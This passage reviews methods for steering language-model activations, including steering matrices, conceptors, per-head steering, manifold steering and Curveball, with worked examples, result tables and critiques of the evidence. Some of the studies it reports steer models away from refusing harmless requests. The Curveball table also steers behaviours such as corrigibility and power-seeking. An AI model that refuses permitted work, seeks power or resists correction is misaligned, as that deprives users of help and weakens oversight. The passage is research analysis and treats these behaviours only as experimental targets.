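Here $\eta_i$ is the difference in activations within pair $i$, and $c_i$ is that pair's question. The function $\lambda$ is a sentence embedding, a vector from a separate model that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. Going through every pair for every input would be slow, but the sum can be rearranged:

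$$M=\sum_i \eta_i\,\lambda(c_i)^{\top},\qquad \eta(x)=M\lambda(x)$$

A researcher computes the *steering matrix* $M$ once and then does a single multiplication for each new input. Rajendran and colleagues write this last step as $Mh(x)$, replacing the embedding with the model's activation. That substitution doesn't follow from their formula, and the product is undefined unless the two vectors have the same dimension. They rescale $\eta(x)$ and add it to selected attention heads, as in inference-time intervention.

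In the earlier invented example, affirmative statements needed the displacement (2, 2) and negated ones (2, −2). Take one pair of each kind, with the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2 & 2\\ 2 & -2\end{pmatrix}$$

and each kind of statement gets exactly the displacement it needs. But suppose the embedding model gives them similar vectors, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The affirmative statement then gets (3.92, 0.08), which points almost the same way as the plain average, (2, 0). So a steering matrix helps only if the embedding separates inputs that need different displacements. An embedding of the question alone can't indicate whether the model's answer will contain "not".

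Rajendran and colleagues tested the matrix on LLaMA 7B with the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The last column gives the KL divergence, which measures how much steering changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

| Method | Accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random direction | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| CCS direction | 26.2% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 27.0% | 0.06 |
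| Difference of means | 28.8% | 0.27 |
| Steering matrix | 29.5% | 0.41 |

The matrix beat the best vector by 0.7 percentage points, or about 6 of the 817 questions. Suppose only one method was right on 36 of the questions, the matrix on 21 and the vector on 15. Two equally good methods would show a gap of at least 6 about 40% of the time. The reported accuracies are averages over three runs, without error bars.

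The matrix also disturbed the model more. In this table, accuracy rises with disturbance, so a difference-of-means vector applied at a higher strength might have matched the matrix's accuracy. Rajendran and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They tested only multiple-choice questions, partly because OpenAI had retired models usually used to score written answers.

### Filters that keep many directions

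A concept may occupy several dimensions at once. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, replace the vector with a *conceptor*, a matrix that keeps the directions in which a set of training activations is large and shrinks the others. For $N$ activations $h_i$, it is

$$C=R\,(R+cI)^{-1},\qquad R=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i h_i^{\top}$$

where the researcher chooses the number $c$. Along each main direction of $R$, the conceptor multiplies an activation by $s/(s+c)$, where $s$ is the average squared size of the training activations in that direction. If $c=1$, the factor is 0.9 for a direction with $s=9$ and 0.1 for one with $s=1/9$. To steer, they either replace $h$ with $\beta Ch$ or mix the two, using $(1-\beta)h+\beta Ch$.

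Conceptors can be combined with logical operations:

$$\text{not } A = I-A,\qquad A \text{ and } B=(A^{-1}+B^{-1}-I)^{-1}$$

"A or B" follows from these two, as in ordinary logic. The table shows the factors for a made-up example where concepts A and B share one direction and only A has a second.

| Conceptor | Shared direction | Direction used only by A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.10 |
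| A and B | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| A or B | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| A and not B | 0.10 | 0.82 |

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B with 300 multiple-choice questions about abortion and LGBTQ rights. Each question had one option about both subjects, one about abortion only, one about LGBTQ rights only and one neutral option. The conceptor for "abortion and not LGBTQ rights" raised the probability of the abortion-only option from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the LGBTQ-only option from 0.31 to 0.22. The conceptor for "abortion and LGBTQ rights" raised the probability of the option about both from 0.29 to 0.34. These shifts are in the intended direction but modest, even with the best settings for each method.

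They also compared conceptors with vectors in ordinary replies to 500 new prompts. They used a classifier to measure how often the steered reply expressed the concept more strongly than the unsteered one.

| Model and concept | Conceptor | Best vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 68% | 56% |
| Gemma 2 2B, politics | 53% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B, depression | 54% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B, sentiment | 72% | 61% |
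| Gemma 2 9B, politics | 60% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B, depression | 57% | 55% |

With 500 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the advantage is clear for sentiment and for politics in the larger model. An earlier comparison on 50 prompts showed wider gaps but was less fair, because the researchers tried 63 combinations of settings per layer for conceptors and 4 for each vector, then kept the best on those same prompts. If each setting had a 50% chance of success on every prompt, the best of 63 independent settings would score about 67% by chance, and the best of 4 about 57%.

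The vectors in these comparisons were also unusual. One was the average activation of the training sentences. The other was the average for positive and negative sentences together, minus the average for random sentences, because the aim was to strengthen sentiment of either kind. In a separate test on the smaller model, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used the standard difference of means. A vector toward positive sentiment succeeded on 64% of positive prompts, compared with 76% for the conceptor. A vector toward negative sentiment succeeded on 72% of negative prompts, compared with 48% for the conceptor.

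This matters for truthfulness, where only one of the two poles is wanted. A conceptor built from both poles can't favor one of them, because $R$ stays the same when an activation $h_i$ is replaced by $-h_i$. If the activations of true and false statements were exact negatives of each other, the two sets would therefore produce identical conceptors. Multiplying a false statement's activation by such a conceptor could strengthen or weaken its truth signal, but wouldn't turn it from false to true.

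The results are also weak evidence about how many dimensions a concept has. In the smaller Gemma model, the sentiment conceptor kept the equivalent of 196.4 directions, but its 200 training sentences could span at most 200, so the figure mostly reflects how many sentences the researchers used. The truth cones described earlier also give no reason to expect a combination of vectors to work better than a single one, because they contain many vectors that each work alone.

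The mixing version of conceptors produced rambling or incoherent replies in 13% of settings, compared with 30% for the vector that subtracts random sentences and 58% for the plain average. The replacement version, which reached the highest scores, produced them in 38%.

### Separate heads for separate concepts

Steering toward several goals at once can make a model worse at all of them. Xiao, Wan and colleagues found this in *Enhancing Multiple Dimensions of Trustworthiness in LLMs via Sparse Activation Control* (2024) when they steered Llama 2 13B toward three goals with an earlier method that adds vectors to whole layers. They wanted the model to correct false premises in questions, decline to state preferences on matters such as capitalism and socialism, and stop refusing harmless requests such as "How to kill a python process".

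Two of these goals conflict. The researchers scored neutrality by how often the model refused and the harmless requests by how often it didn't, so a vector that makes the model refuse more often in general raises the first score and lowers the second.

To solve this, they steered each goal through its own attention heads. To find them, they ran the model on a question and on a minimally changed version that should get the opposite response, such as "How to stop a python process". They then fixed every component at its activation for the first question, except one head, which they gave its activation from the second. A large change in the output meant the head mattered for that task. Few heads mattered for each task, and the sets for different tasks overlapped little.

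They also replaced the constant shift in each head. With means $\mu^-$ and $\mu^+$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma^-$ and $\Sigma^+$ for undesired and desired behaviour, the new activation is

$$h'=(\Sigma^{+})^{1/2}(\Sigma^{-})^{-1/2}(h-\mu^-)+\mu^+$$

In one dimension, suppose the undesired activations have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the desired ones have mean 10 and standard deviation 3. An activation of 3 is one standard deviation above the undesired mean, so it moves to 13, one standard deviation above the desired mean. Likewise, an activation of 1 moves to 7. A constant shift of 8 would instead move 3 to 11 and 1 to 9.

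Xiao and colleagues report that controlling all three behaviours together worked about as well as controlling each alone, without harming general abilities. Correcting false premises is closely related to truthfulness, and GPT-4 judged replies in the model's own words, so this result is more relevant than a multiple-choice score. The method differs from layer-wide vectors in both where and how it steers the model, so better results don't by themselves show which difference helped. Using separate heads also can't prevent side effects when two goals share an atomic concept, such as caution, or when the same head carries both.

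### Why the error in a vector can help or hurt

Gao and colleagues offer an explanation of interference, not a remedy. For one text, they take the difference between the model's activation when the prompt asks for a concept and when it doesn't. This difference is the *axis* for that text. A general steering vector splits into a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it:

$$v=v_{\text{axis}}+v_{\perp}$$

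Under the cylindrical representation hypothesis, a vector's effect depends on its length along an axis, its distance from that axis and its angle around it. Suppose the axis is (1, 0, 0) and the model expresses the concept in proportion to the dot product with (1, 2, 0). The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0) have the same length and are both about 18 degrees from the axis, but they lie on opposite sides of it, so their dot products are 5 and 1.

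In experiments with 100 concepts on two models, Gao and colleagues shrank the perpendicular part of the steering vector in steps. As they shrank it, the text stayed coherent at higher steering strengths, but the concept also needed a higher strength to appear. They interpret this as the separate contribution of the perpendicular part. A simpler possible explanation is that shrinking one part shortens the whole vector. If a vector is 60 degrees from the axis, removing its perpendicular part halves its length, and a vector half as long would need a higher steering strength to produce either the concept or incoherence.

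They also tested whether texts with similar axes respond similarly to steering. If the axis determined which angles help, the concept should appear at similar strengths in such texts, but the correlation was −0.03. Because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis, no rule based only on the axis and the steering vector can reliably predict the result. A rule that also used the activation might do better.

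This account would be awkward to turn into a steering method. Finding the axis for a new text requires prompting the model for the concept, and that prompt alone may already produce the effect that steering was meant to have.

### From Monday to Thursday around a circle

Wurgaft and colleagues used *manifold steering* to move activations around the loop formed by the days of the week. For questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", they collected activations at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B and reduced them to 64 dimensions. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages in calendar order. To steer, they moved along this curve and replaced the model's activation with the point they had reached.

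Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). The table compares the two paths to Thursday.

| Share of the path | Around the circle | Straight line | Straight line's distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0), Monday | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1/3 | (0.62, 0.78), Tuesday | (0.37, 0.14) | 0.39 |
| 2/3 | (−0.22, 0.97), Wednesday | (−0.27, 0.29) | 0.39 |
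| 1 | (−0.90, 0.43), Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | 1 |

Tuesday or Wednesday is the nearest day for two-thirds of the path around the circle, but for only the middle 29% of the straight line, where the point is too close to the centre to represent any day clearly. This fits the jumps between non-neighbouring days that Wurgaft and colleagues observed on straight paths.

They measured how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it produces without steering. Lower is better.

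| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also worked backwards from the output, searching for activations that would make it change naturally from one value to the next. The resulting paths resembled the fitted curve more than a straight line. For weekdays, the curve accounted for 77% of the variation in these paths and the line for 42%. For ages, the figures were 47% and 24%, so even the curve left more than half of the variation unexplained.

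The method extends to two dimensions. When the researchers taught a model an arbitrary 5-by-5 grid of words through examples in the prompt, moving along one coordinate of a fitted surface changed the row without changing the column.

Following the curve helps with the values between the endpoints, but it is unclear what these would be for a statement that is either true or false. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal and sycophancy among the abstract concepts still to be tested. They also relied on knowing the order of the values before fitting the curve.

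### Moving a predicted distribution

Intermediate values matter more when a model represents a quantity. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution. As the mean rose from 300 to 700 with a standard deviation of 100, the average activation traced a curve.

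The researchers then steered activations for a mean of 300 toward those for 700, aiming to stop at 500. On the straight path, the spread of the predictions was much too large when their mean reached 500. Steering along the fitted curve kept the spread much closer to 100.

The failure of the straight path is not obvious, because they steered the last layer. If activations went directly into the softmax formula and the predictions were perfectly normal, the halfway point would average the two sets of log-probabilities:

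$$\tfrac12\left[-\frac{(y-300)^2}{2\cdot100^2}-\frac{(y-700)^2}{2\cdot100^2}\right]=-\frac{(y-500)^2}{2\cdot100^2}+\text{constant}$$

That is a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100, as intended. The extra spread must come from something this calculation omits, such as the normalisation step before the softmax or predictions that aren't quite normal far from their mean.

Sarfati and colleagues found a similar contrast when they steered with probes. Moving along the difference between the probes for means of 300 and 700 distorted the model's predictions. Steering smoothly through a series of probes for the means in between kept the spread of the predictions steady, but only from about 300 to 500. All their tests used numbers, and they point out that language rarely offers a continuous scale like the mean.

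### Curves for behaviours and traits

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied curved steering to behaviours with no natural order. It used kernel principal component analysis with a polynomial kernel of degree 2 or 3, which in effect adds products of coordinates as new coordinates and then finds the main directions of variation. The method maps an activation into this new space, adds the difference between the two class means there, and maps the result back. It also restores any part of the original activation that the mapping lost. A straight line in the new space becomes a curve in the original activation space, so different inputs can move by different amounts and in different directions.

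A concept can become readable along one direction in a new space without becoming easy to steer there, as the earlier example of negation shows. In that example, $p$ was 1 if a city and country belonged together, $q$ was 1 if the statement contained "not", and no single direction separated true from false. Adding the product $pq$ as a third coordinate solves this, because $p+q-2pq$ is 1 for every true statement and 0 for every false one. But adding the difference between the class means, (0, 0, −½), moves the false statement at (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, ½). No activation has $p=1$, $q=1$ and $pq=½$, so this point can only be mapped back approximately.

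Raval and colleagues compared the method with a difference of means on two small models. For the four behaviours, the table gives the increase in the probability of the matching multiple-choice answer, in percentage points. For the four traits, it gives the increase in a judge's score out of 100 for open-ended replies.

| Behaviour or trait | Phi-3.5-mini, vector | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, vector | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball |
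|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curveball did better than the vector in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. In open-ended replies, it did better in three, worse in four and equally well in one, and two of the Llama results were much worse. The vector hardly changed Phi's multiple-choice answers but raised its trait scores by 61 to 90 points. The vector could evidently steer Phi, so its strength may have been set too low in the multiple-choice test.

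Raval and colleagues also checked whether Curveball moved an activation further when its counterpart in the other class was further away, and the results fit this split. The rank correlation between the two distances was between 0.38 and 0.54 for the three behaviours on which Curveball beat the vector in both models, and −0.42 for corrigibility. It was between 0 and 0.14 for the four open-ended traits, so Curveball hardly adapted to the distance for these traits.

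Their evidence that the activations are curved is weaker. They trained networks to compress activations into a few coordinates, then divided the distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the compressed points. They treat ratios other than 1 as a sign of curvature. But a flat surface also gives a ratio of 3 if the network shrinks every distance to a third, and the ratio varies between pairs of points if the network shrinks some directions more than others.

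### The cost of more flexible steering

The table lists what each method requires beyond an ordinary steering vector, and where researchers have tested it.

| Method | Additional requirements | Concepts tested |
|---|---|---|
| Steering matrix | An embedding of every input | Truthfulness, by multiple choice |
| Conceptor | A large matrix for each layer and one more setting to tune | Sentiment, politics and depression in written replies; politics and social issues by multiple choice |
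| Separate heads | A causal test of each head and a covariance matrix for each one chosen | False premises, neutrality and needless refusals, in written replies |
| Manifold steering | Values in a known order, with examples of each | Weekdays, months, letters, ages and positions |
| Curve of predicted distributions | Examples across a range of known means | The mean of a list of numbers |
| Curveball | 8,000 to 10,000 examples per concept and extra computation for every token | Four behaviours by multiple choice; four traits in written replies |

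More flexible methods can overfit more easily. A steering vector for one layer of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, whereas a conceptor has about 2.7 million distinct entries, estimated from 200 sentences. The constant $c$ reduces overfitting by shrinking directions that the data support poorly, but someone has to choose its value. Estimating a covariance matrix can also take more data than is available. An attention head in Llama 2 13B has 128 dimensions, and the dataset on neutrality has 120 questions. If each question supplied one activation, the covariance matrix would have no inverse, and the mapping would be unusable without some correction.

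Only the steering matrix and steering through separate attention heads improved truthfulness or something close to it, and the matrix's gain was too small to matter much. Steering along a curve gave the clearest gains for weekdays, ages and other concepts whose values have a known order.

The choice of baselines also favors the new methods. The vectors they outperformed came from averages, principal components or probes, and none had been trained to steer. On *AxBench*, trained vectors did much better than averages. Until someone compares the more flexible methods with a trained vector, their gains could come as easily from the weakness of averaged vectors as from the limits of a single direction.
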